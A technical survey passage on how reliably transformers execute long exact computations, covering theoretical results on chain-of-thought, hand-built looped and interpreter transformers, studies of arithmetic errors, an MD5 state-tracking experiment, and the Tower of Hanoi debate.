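These constructions can be faster than a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape one cell at a time. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a construction for a word RAM, an idealized computer that, like a real one, can fetch any memory cell directly. The weights contain a separate group of attention heads for each line of the program. All the groups fetch their operands at once, and a feed-forward network keeps only those for the line due to run.

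#### The assumptions

The limits on transformers in Merrill and Sabharwal's table hold under fairly general conditions, mainly the cap on precision. The positive results require additional assumptions. Each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and gives the others none, whereas the softmax function in real models gives every position at least a little weight. The positive results also assume that a position cannot attend to itself and that each part of a layer can normalize a chosen portion of its input instead of all of it.

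None of these differs greatly from practice, and *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) cites later work that proves the same kind of universality for softmax attention. I don't expect the remaining differences to matter much.

A transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that an ordinary algorithm can simulate $t$ written steps on an input of length $n$ in time of roughly $t^2 + n^2$, which is polynomial whenever $t$ is. SAT, the problem that SMT solvers extend, is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial number of written steps is enough for every set of constraints. Exact solvers face the same barrier and can also take exponentially long on hard inputs. They are faster and more exact in practice, but the theory does not show that they can solve problems that written steps cannot.

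Even so, speed is a large advantage. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably intractable in practice.

### How many steps a problem needs

A model that could compress a long calculation into a few tokens would have fewer chances to make a mistake. Amiri and colleagues asked how far such compression can go. Their main example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The obvious method is to write the running parity after each bit, which takes as many steps as there are bits. For 10110, the model writes odd, odd, even, odd, odd.

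They proved that transformers with "unique hard attention", in which every head attends to exactly one position, cannot compute parity with a chain of thought substantially shorter than the input. If the number of steps grows more slowly than the number of bits, one can fix some of the bits so that every head attends to those and the answer no longer depends on the rest, which still make up a constant fraction of the input. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so the transformer must get some inputs wrong.

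The argument is less obvious than it may seem, because each head attends to only one position, but the whole input determines which one. For example, a single head that attends to a 0 if there is one can test whether all the bits are 1, with no written steps.

For finite-state machines in this setting, the transformer needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input length. The swap task needs a proportional number because it lies outside AC0. Amiri and colleagues proved linear lower bounds for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one point of a network is reachable from another, and showed that all their bounds are close to the best possible.

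The main weakness of these bounds is that they depend on hard attention. Softmax attention can express both parity and multiplication without any written steps, so the theorems don't strictly apply to the models people use. Experiments suggest the bounds are still a decent guide. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits while writing only every $k$-th running parity. This worked when $k$ was about 3 or less, so the models could do around three updates per token but not many more. Replacing the running parities with dots helped much less, even with more dots than bits, which fits Wei and colleagues' results with dots in prompts. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote traces that grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

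If long problems need long traces, a model can't avoid the limit set by the horizon formula by compressing its traces, so reliability has to come from the accuracy of each step.

### What the theorems leave open

All the positive results construct weights by hand to prove that suitable weights exist. The proofs don't imply that training would find those weights.

Amiri and colleagues cite constructions of transformers that compute parity in a direct answer, but in practice transformers consistently struggle to learn it on long inputs. Drawing on earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, they explain that parity is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any one bit flips the answer. Weights that compute such a function lie in a very narrow region, where a slight change ruins the result, and training by small adjustments rarely ends there. Writing out the running parity removes most of the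 difficulty, because each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next bit.

Written steps help by making some problems solvable that probably would not be otherwise, and by making others learnable that were already solvable. Arithmetic is in TC0, so under the logarithmic-precision model, written steps can help with it only in the second way.

Li and colleagues tested the first reason with small transformers trained on large amounts of artificial data. Addition modulo a number is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for parity, which is addition modulo 2. Amiri and colleagues' finding about long inputs doesn't contradict this, because a model can learn parity up to some length and still fail on longer inputs. On three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently sequential, including composing permutations, shallow transformers succeeded when they wrote out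 steps, while transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed.

The proofs also don't estimate how close training can bring the error rate to zero. In a construction, the weights are set so that every step is correct. A trained model that gives the right digit a probability of 99.9% will sometimes write a different one, unless the software always picks the most likely token. The proofs do support the reliability view, because they show that the architecture doesn't make such errors unavoidable.

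### Looped transformers as computers

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou and colleagues (2023) show more concretely that a transformer can be exact, by building one. The transformer runs in a loop, with the output of its last layer fed back into the first. Its input, which they compare to a punchcard, holds both the program and the memory. A fixed number of layers carries out one instruction on each pass through the loop.

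A ten-layer transformer can be designed to run programs that use only one kind of instruction, called SUBLEQ. It subtracts one stored number from another, saves the result, and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or negative. This instruction is enough for any computation. For example, to add 5 to 3, the program subtracts 5 from 0 to get −5, then subtracts −5 from 3 to get 8.

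Turkcan's *Loom* extends this to 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions, and the looped transformer has run a Snake game and a 284-instruction Sudoku solver. Turkcan calculated every weight instead of training the model.

The design shows where exactness comes from. A transformer's feed-forward networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which changes gradually, while a computer needs sharp yes-or-no decisions. For whole numbers, a difference of two ReLUs provides one:

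$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } t < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $t = 4$ this is 5 − 4 = 1, and with $t = -1$ it is 0 − 0 = 0. Turkcan builds subtraction out of such differences, proves that the result is correct, and also checks it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

*Loom* uses softmax attention, so its heads always give some weight to positions other than the one they select, which introduces small errors. To correct them, the last layer resets every stored bit. *Loom* represents bits as −1 and +1, and the layer changes any value within 0.1 of either to exactly that value, so an error of 0.03 in one instruction does not carry over to the next. Nye and colleagues hoped that writing definite digits would do something similar for language models, and it does, but only for errors too small to change the digit.

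Unlike a language model reasoning in text, a looped transformer overwrites its memory in place, and every position can attend to every other, including later ones. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought (2025)*, a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that written steps can do in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds is only logarithmic. The swap task makes this plausible, since each loop can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, while written tokens appear one at a time.

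### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an exact machine that is closer to a language model, because it computes by generating tokens. Tzamos and colleagues at Percepta, an AI company, built an interpreter for WebAssembly into the weights of a small transformer. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set, and existing compilers can translate C and C++ programs into it. A program to add 3 and 5 has instructions to store 3, store 5, add, and output the result. The transformer then writes a trace with 3, 5 and 8, outputs 8 and halts.

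The trace is the machine's only memory, so the transformer has to look things up in it, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. Tzamos uses attention heads whose queries and keys have just two numbers each. A value stored at address $j$ gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a lookup of address $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The match score is the sum of the products:

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i - j)^2$$

The score is highest when $j = i$. For a lookup of address 3, the scores of addresses 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Identical keys get identical scores, so a full machine also needs a way to prefer the newest of several values stored at one address.

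The winning margin is always 1, which causes two difficulties. First, ordinary softmax attention would give address 3 only about 56% of the weight in this example, and the head would return a blend of all five values. Percepta's design therefore uses hard attention, which selects only the highest-scoring address. (*Loom* approximates this by multiplying its scores by 10.) Second, the squares grow quickly. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number exactly only up to $4096^2$, so a larger memory needs either a different encoding or more precise numbers, which the theorists provide for by assuming that precision grows with the input.

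Two-dimensional keys were used mainly for speed. Ordinary attention compares the millionth token's query with a million keys. If the keys are points in a plane, the highest-scoring key is the one farthest in the query's direction. That key lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Searching the hull takes a number of comparisons proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, so about 20 for a million.

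The transformer has seven layers with 18 attention heads each, and represents each token as a list of 36 numbers. Percepta reports that it generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, needs at most five tokens per instruction, and solves a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At that speed, three minutes is 5.4 million tokens, or at least a million instructions. A model that got 99.99% of instructions right would make about a hundred errors in a run of that length.

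These are the company's figures, and the post included neither code nor weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes a small independent rebuild, made in a day and a half by an AI system and a software architect with no background in machine learning research. It had 12 kinds of instruction and 964 constructed parameters, and its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter on every test program, including ones with loops. Lookups were 35 times faster than a full scan with 50,000 entries. *llm-as-computer* (oaustegard) later extended the design to 55 instructions, including multiplication and division. The rebuild confirms that the method works, but it doesn't verify Percepta's speed or Sudoku results.

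### Constructed weights and learned weights

Tzamos's statement that the model "learns an interpreter" is misleading, because Percepta constructed the weights, as Giannou and colleagues and Turkcan did. The next sentence of the post refers to the "compilation machinery" that generated the weights, and the post later presents compilation as an alternative to training.

The machine adds only a limited amount to the dispute over text reasoning. It shows that generating one token after another need not lead to accumulating errors, but it does so by acting as an interpreter, and a person or a model still has to write the program. If that program is based on a misread word problem, an interpreter inside the weights would run it as faithfully as Python does. Percepta suggests pairing such a machine with a general language model. This would move execution back inside the model, but the language model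 would still have to do the planning and formalization.

Others have already put exact computers inside working language models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two earlier projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, which gave the language model Qwen3.5-4B extra layers that act as a 32-bit processor. The processor can run a tiny story-writing model as a C program, but each token of the small model takes about 53,000 tokens of the large one, which is far more computation than an external interpreter would need.

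Number formats are again the main obstacle. Qwen's weights use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number from −256 to 256 but skips some beyond that, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained a story-writing model with small whole-number weights and neurons that are either on or off, which keeps every intermediate sum within that range. They then compiled the trained model into 40 extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The compiled model needs only one Qwen token per character, and in their tests it produced the same characters as a standalone whole-number version.

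In that case the weights are learned and the execution is exact, but "exact" means faithful to the small model, which may still write a bad story. The restrictions also made the small model worse at predicting text. Encoding unseen stories took 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs.

It is less clear whether training can produce an exact interpreter directly. Turkcan cites a proof by Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn to execute binary addition and multiplication exactly, in an idealized model of training. In the austegard.com rebuild, the AI system spent five of thirteen phases trying to train a transformer to execute the same kind of programs before it constructed the weights. At best, the trained model produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. It fetched both numbers from memory without error and correctly identified when to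 add them, but it often got the sum wrong. One small project can't establish that training must fail in this way, and a larger or better-trained model might well have succeeded. The architecture did not cause the errors, since the constructed version of the same design added correctly every time.

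## Arithmetic errors in written reasoning

Language models that calculate in text sometimes have the right numbers and still get the sum wrong, as the trained transformer in the austegard.com rebuild did. Arithmetic is good for studying such mistakes because anyone can check every intermediate number.

### One long multiplication

In an example from *Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked for 378 × 64 gave 24,072. The correct answer is 24,192. The school method multiplies 378 by each digit of 64 and adds the two partial products:

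```
    378
  ×  64
  -----
   1512    378 × 4
  22680    378 × 60
  -----
  24192
```

In the first line, 4 × 8 is 32, which leaves 2 and carries 3. Then 4 × 7 + 3 is 31, which leaves 1 and carries 3, and 4 × 3 + 3 is 15, so the line is 1512. In the second line, 6 × 8 is 48, which leaves 8 and carries 4. Then 6 × 7 + 4 is 46, which leaves 6 and carries 4, and 6 × 3 + 4 is 22. The result, 2268, shifts one place to the left because the 6 stands for 60. In the final addition, only the hundreds column, 5 + 6, produces a carry.

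A slip can enter at any of these points:

| Slip | What changes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied digits | 378 becomes 387 in the second line, which then reads 23220 | 24,732 |
| Lost carry | The 3 from 4 × 8 disappears, so the first line reads 1482 | 24,162 |
| Missing shift | The second line stays at 2268 | 3,780 |
| Skipped line | The first line never enters the sum | 22,680 |

In each case, the answer is wrong even though every later operation is correct. A quick estimate of 400 × 60 = 24,000 exposes the missing shift but not the lost carry.

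The model's answer was 120 too low. Misreading 378 as 348 in the first line would produce exactly this error, but so would misreading it as 376 in the second. The final answer alone can't show which happened, if either did. The same model got this product right when the prompt included the procedure and a worked example.

Answering directly is even harder, because the model writes the leftmost digit first. To write the 4 in 24,192, it must already have accounted for the carry from the hundreds column.

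### What a calculator fixed in 2022

Many early errors on word problems came from faults other than arithmetic. Of the 50 wrong LaMDA answers that Wei and colleagues read, only 8% would have been right with correct arithmetic alone. In one of these, Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, and the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600. Another 16% used a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, such as 15 × 30 for 15 × 50, and 22% left out one step. The rest had major errors. Arithmetic errors also appeared alongside other faults in 34% of the answers.

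Wei and colleagues then added a Python calculator that recomputed each equation in the chain of thought and used the corrected result in later equations. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of simpler word problems, many of which need only one or two steps.

| Model | GSM8K, text only | GSM8K, with calculator | MAWPS, text only | MAWPS, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
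| UL2 20B | 4.4 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 42.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3 | 17.8 | 57.9 | 69.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9 | 49.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Codex | 63.1 | 65.4 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

On GSM8K, the calculator added between 1.7 and 3.5 points, so most of the errors must have had other causes. On MAWPS, it helped the two weakest models a lot, since they could often set up a one-step problem they couldn't calculate, but about 70% of their errors remained.

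This may seem to contradict Sprague and colleagues, who found that nearly all of the benefit of written steps on GSM8K comes from execution. But they compared written calculation with no written calculation, while Wei and colleagues started with models that were already writing out their steps. GSM8K's numbers are mostly small, so writing the steps down had already removed most of the execution errors. (With the large numbers of GSM8K-Hard, many more of them remain.)

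These models are old. Leading models now score about 99% on GSM8K, according to the benchmark tracker CodeSOTA, so there are almost no errors left to classify.

### Bare multiplication in 2023

A GSM8K score also mixes understanding, planning and calculation, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out. Multiplication problems with no story isolate calculation much better. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave such problems to the models of the time. ChatGPT got 55% of products of two 3-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%, but both fell to nearly zero on larger numbers. Including worked examples with every digit product and carry in the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but it still fell to zero as the numbers grew.

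Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on calculations with every step written out.

They compared every intermediate value with the correct one to find where the written calculations went wrong. A value has a local error if its inputs are right but the operation is done incorrectly. It has a propagation error if the operation is done correctly but an input is wrong. In the lost-carry example above, forgetting the 3 is a local error. The final 24,162 is a propagation error, because 1482 + 22,680 does equal 24,162.

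Values near the start of a calculation were almost always correct, but the share of correct values fell towards zero deeper in, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorized single operations and couldn't combine them. But a model that knew the whole procedure and made one local error would also show mostly propagation errors, because that error would carry into every value that depends on it.

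The failure on larger sizes and the results on 4-digit by 2-digit products are better evidence for their view. The training data had no products of that size, and 82.3% of the model's correct final answers on them came after a calculation with at least one error. The model evidently did not get those answers just by following its own steps.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that compounding errors may fundamentally limit transformers. Their argument is the pessimistic reading of the horizon formula, because their proofs assume that the error rate per step stays above some fixed level.

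### Why training misses the middle digits

Transformers can in principle multiply without writing out the steps, but they have trouble learning to. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers. The model got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the whole products. A 12-layer model did no better.

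The reason becomes clearer if one multiplies column by column. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the ones digits. Column $k$ collects every digit product that belongs there, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

$$\hat{c}_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 378 × 64, the column totals are:

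- ones: 8 × 4 = 32
- tens: 8 × 6 + 7 × 4 + 3 = 79
- hundreds: 7 × 6 + 3 × 4 + 7 = 61
- thousands: 3 × 6 + 6 = 24

The last digits are 2, 9, 1 and 4, and the final carry of 2 goes in front, which gives 24,192 again.

The outer digits of a product are the easiest to get right. The ones digit depends only on the product of the factors' ones digits, and the leading digit depends mostly on the factors' leading digits. A middle digit of a 4-digit by 4-digit product depends on up to four products of digit pairs and on a carry from all the columns to its right. The small transformer, which wrote its answers with the ones digit first, learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest. It never learned the four in between, however long it trained.

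Two changes to the training fixed this. The first is implicit chain-of-thought, an earlier method by Deng and colleagues. The training examples at first include the partial products and running sums in full. Each round of training then removes eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer are left. The two-layer model trained this way reached 100% without writing any steps.

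For the second, Bai and colleagues left out the written steps and added another training target. As the model produced each digit, a linear readout from two of its attention heads had to predict the column total $\hat{c}_k$ (79, 61 and so on in the example). This raised the same small model's accuracy to 99%.

The problem was the training, not the architecture. Ordinary training rewarded only the final digits, and the model learned a solution that ignored distant digits it needed. Both repairs give the model the intermediate results during training. Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly, however. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier project that got a 2-billion-parameter model to about 95% accuracy.

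*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependency in multiplication comes from writing numbers in a single line. With the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good point about multiplication, but it is of limited use to a language model, which has to read and write in a line.

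### Rough size and exact digits

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarizes several studies that looked inside models to see how they get sums right. Zhou and colleagues found that models represent numbers partly as waves of different lengths. A wave that repeats every ten numbers records the last digit, while a very long one records the approximate size. In the models they studied, the feed-forward layers mainly estimated the size of the answer and the attention layers computed exact remainders.

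To add 47 and 38, for example, a model can estimate that the sum is in the eighties, work out that it ends in 5, and combine the two to get 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the representation of numbers as a helix that winds around as the digits repeat and moves forward as the number grows. They found that models manipulate the helices of two numbers to build the helix of their sum. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.

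Language models do arithmetic differently from the method taught in school, and they make different errors. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models identify the first digit of a product more reliably than the last, although the last is much easier for a person. For example, a person can find the last digit of 378 × 64 just by multiplying 8 × 4. A model that estimated the size of a product well but computed its exact digits less reliably would show this pattern.

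Bolton and colleagues looked for such traces in five small models' direct answers to 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time (for example, 6 or 2 instead of 8), compared with about 44% by chance.

That fits what Bai and colleagues found in their repaired model, which arranged the ten digits as two parallel pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. The pentagons are evidently easier to tell apart than their corners. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it may be specific to the Qwen family. Nobody has yet tested it by intervening inside Qwen3.5-2B.

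### Long sums in 2026

The most thorough recent test of arithmetic by number length is *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems for each length. Only one version of Gemini had tools, and the models were instructed to write just the answer. The strongest were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Accuracy fell for all of them as the numbers got longer, and at 20 digits most of the models tested were already making a noticeable number of mistakes.

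Two kinds of mistake explained 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, if 555,555 shifts one place to the left, 555,555 + 123,456 comes out as 5,679,006. The other is a carry error in a column that sums to exactly 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, the ones column sums to 9, so nothing carries, and a model that writes 39 has carried by mistake.

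Misalignment seems to be related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that use one token per digit misaligned numbers more often overall.

Carry errors behaved more like independent events. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability $p$, its chance of getting $n$ of them right is $(1-p)^n$, the same expression as in the horizon formula. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. An error rate of 1% on those columns would make about 14% of such sums wrong. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B well and some of the other models only roughly.

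The newest multiplication results are much better than those from 2023. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test last updated in June 2026, each model attempted seven products five times, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. Seven products is a very small sample, and nearly all of them use digits in counting order, so some may have appeared in the models' training data.

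According to the page, no model solved the nine-digit product in May 2025. That comparison is unreliable because the expected answer was wrong: JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit result, so the test could have marked a correct answer as a mistake.

Smaller open models still vary a great deal, both in accuracy and in how much they benefit from repeated attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, had eight open reasoning models attempt sums and products of up to ten digits 32 times each. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. Trying again helps with random slips but not with a faulty procedure. For example, if two models both average 50%, one with an even chance on every problem will almost certainly solve each of them within 32 attempts, while one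 that is always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the rest will never solve more than half.

### Sums inside an argument

For long sums like these, a model can use a code interpreter. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could run code. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

The case for always using a tool is weaker when the sums are small and scattered through a text. A model discussing which of two jobs suits someone better might subtract commuting costs, convert a weekly figure to a yearly one, and mention that one pension is about a third larger. Nobody has asked for a calculation, so the model first has to identify these steps as arithmetic. Such sums are easy, but there can be many. At 99.9% accuracy for each, a document with 200 sums has about an 18% chance of at least one error.

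Wei and colleagues' calculator recomputed every equation automatically, which avoided the problem of noticing. But it couldn't work on phrases like "about a third larger", which aren't equations. It also carried results into later equations by matching text, which is fragile, and it lowered PaLM's score on one set of word problems from 73.9% to 72.6%. A model could instead collect all its figures in a script at the end and run it. This would catch calculation errors, but the model would still have to translate each remark into code correctly.

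Some ability to calculate also helps a model check its tools. To recognize that a program's output of 3,780 is far too small for 378 × 64, the model needs a rough estimate before the program returns its answer. Even small models estimate the size of an answer fairly well.

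## Losing track of state over many steps

A model can perform each calculation correctly and still get a wrong result if it applies an operation to the wrong number or skips one. State tracking means keeping the values of changing quantities correct through a sequence of updates. In practice it also includes knowing one's place in the sequence.

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the model both performed the operations and tracked the state. If exact software performs the operations, the model only has to carry the results from one step to the next.

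### An MD5 hash in 196 tool calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a language model compute MD5 hashes this way. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit "digest", usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. It keeps four 32-bit numbers, or words, called $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and updates them in 64 rounds. Round $i$ calculates one new value:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \big((a + f(b,c,d) + K_i + M_g) \lll s_i\big)$$

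Here $f$ combines three of the words bit by bit, $M_g$ is a piece of the text, and $K_i$ and $s_i$ are constants for the round. The additions drop anything above 32 bits, and $\lll$ shifts the bits to the left and puts those that fall off back on the right. The words then change places. Only one value is new, and the other three move along:

| Word | Before the first round | After the first round |
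|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1732584193 | 271733878 (was $d$) |
| $b$ | 4023233417 | the new value |
| $c$ | 2562383102 | 4023233417 (was $b$) |
| $d$ | 271733878 | 2562383102 (was $c$) |

Software tools did all the arithmetic. Each round took three calls: one for the constants, one for $f$ and one for the new value. With two more calls to start and two to finish, a hash took 196 calls. The tools did not keep the four words between calls, so the model itself had to copy the right ten-digit numbers into each call and make the exchange in the table. Pai and Xian compared every call with a reference implementation. They also avoided well-known inputs, whose digests the model might have memorized. A run with a wrong word in any round got no credit, because that error makes the whole digest wrong.

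The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token. On Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, 34 runs produced a digest and 21 of these (62%) were right, which is the basis for the abstract's statement that the model succeeds on a majority of completed runs. Another 71 logged runs on Fireworks produced no digest, so 21 of all 105 runs (20%) succeeded. In many of the 71, the model went in circles or stopped early. Some were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted, but they don't say how many, so the real success rate is probably between 20% and 62%. On Groq, a second provider, two runs produced digests, both wrong, and 71 others produced none. Pai and Xian describe all these counts as provisional.

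By the horizon formula, a 62% success rate over 196 calls corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call, and a 20% success rate corresponds to about 99.2%, which is still good for a single step.

#### State errors and arithmetic errors

The most common new error in the failed runs was exchanging the four words incorrectly. From then on, the model gave the tools wrong numbers, which they processed correctly. Other runs repeated or skipped calls. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs did. Skipping those eight rounds omits 24 calls, which would explain why one of Pai and Xian's examples finished after 172 calls. MD5 uses a different function $f$ for each group of 16 rounds, and rounds 40 to 47 are the second half of one group. The model seems to have treated that group as finished when it was only half done.

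State errors unsurprisingly dominated when the model had exact tools, because it had no arithmetic to get wrong. A harder version of the experiment is more informative. It replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which calculated each operation three times, and the majority result went back to the first copy. The second copy typically slipped when dropping the part of a sum above 32 bits. It would add the numbers correctly and then subtract $2^{32}$ once instead of twice. Voting removed most of these slips. According to Pai and Xian, the runs that still failed did so overwhelmingly because the first copy had carried the words forward incorrectly, and correcting all of the arithmetic did not fix them.

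This comparison favours the arithmetic, though. Each calculation had three attempts and a short, fresh context, while the copy that carried the state had one attempt and a growing transcript. Pai and Xian give no error counts for this version either. The result is good evidence that state errors remain when the arithmetic is exact, but weaker evidence that carrying the state is harder than doing the arithmetic.

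#### Keeping the reasoning trace

The model writes its reasoning in a channel separate from its visible messages. Some providers' software feeds the earlier reasoning back to the model at every turn, and some removes or rejects it. Runs without the earlier reasoning collapsed, typically within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text into the visible messages did not help.

Pai and Xian compare the reasoning channel to a working memory, but missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the four words also appeared in the record of earlier tool calls. Perhaps training had accustomed the model to finding its reasoning in that channel, so it did badly when the reasoning was elsewhere or missing. This would also explain why moving the text did not help. Sinha and colleagues suggested almost the opposite for Qwen3, whose software deletes old traces. They thought the deletion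 may have protected the model from its own earlier mistakes. So whether old traces help probably depends on the model's training.

Both authors work at the company Leanmcp.com and conclude that a model can run long, exact procedures without a hand-built controller. They mention accounting and compliance as possible uses, but even at the higher of the two success rates, more than a third of such procedures would give a wrong result.

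### Losing the place in a program

A code world model is a language model trained to imitate an interpreter in text. It writes the line that runs next, then the values of all the variables, and repeats. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where one such model goes wrong.

One test used the swap task, which written steps make much easier for a transformer. The program had five variables, and every line rearranged all of their values. In a shorter example with three variables, $a$ is 6, $b$ is 8 and $c$ is 6, and the next line of the program is:

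```python
a, b, c = b, a, c
```

This should give 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote the wrong command, `a, b, c = c, a, b`, and correctly computed its result as 6, 6 and 8.

On programs of more than 64 lines, the model's accuracy collapsed, and most failures began with a wrong command like this one. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at every step, so that the model only had to write the new values, it got 90% of 128-line programs right. That corresponds to about 99.92% accuracy per line, and to a 50% horizon of roughly 840 lines if the error rate stayed the same. Rahmani concludes that such models can carry state faithfully for "hundreds of steps", which is plausible, although the tests stopped at 128 lines.

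Copying the next line is harder than carrying out the rearrangement, perhaps because the values of the variables don't indicate which line comes next. The model has to find its place by looking for the last line it wrote. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five values, so a program of 128 lines must contain repeats, and a model that finds the wrong copy of a line continues from the wrong place. Rahmani did not test this explanation, but the skipped rounds in MD5 look like a similar loss of place. A real interpreter avoids the problem by storing its position in the program, just as it stores the variables.

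Single updates can fail for some kinds of data. Rahmani had the model work through five nested functions on numbers, lists and several other types, and it solved all ten problems of each type. On strings, its accuracy was 75% for two nested functions and 25% for five. It averaged 95.3% on the same functions one at a time, so if its errors were independent, its accuracy for five would have been about 79%.

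The likely cause is how text splits into tokens. The characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but in the string "a-.-.b" they end up in other tokens. A model asked to split the string at "-." can therefore miss the separator. Each function also changes the string, which changes the tokens the next function has to work on.

Writing out the full state also takes many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programs, 4.1% of the model's traces exceeded the 8,000-token limit before finishing.

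### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about executing many steps in text concerns the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

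In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to write out all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi without tools. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks and stayed near zero beyond that, and including the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have limits in exact computation and fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

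A constant error rate per move would also produce a sudden drop. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. If its accuracy per move were the same at every size, it would solve about 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

But some of the results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most likely token, which removes random sampling errors. It did worse and solved nothing at eight disks, so the errors were evidently not just due to random sampling.

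#### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, replied within days. One objection was that long solutions don't fit in the output. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. In another person's replication, a model had stopped listing moves and written that this was "to avoid making this too long".

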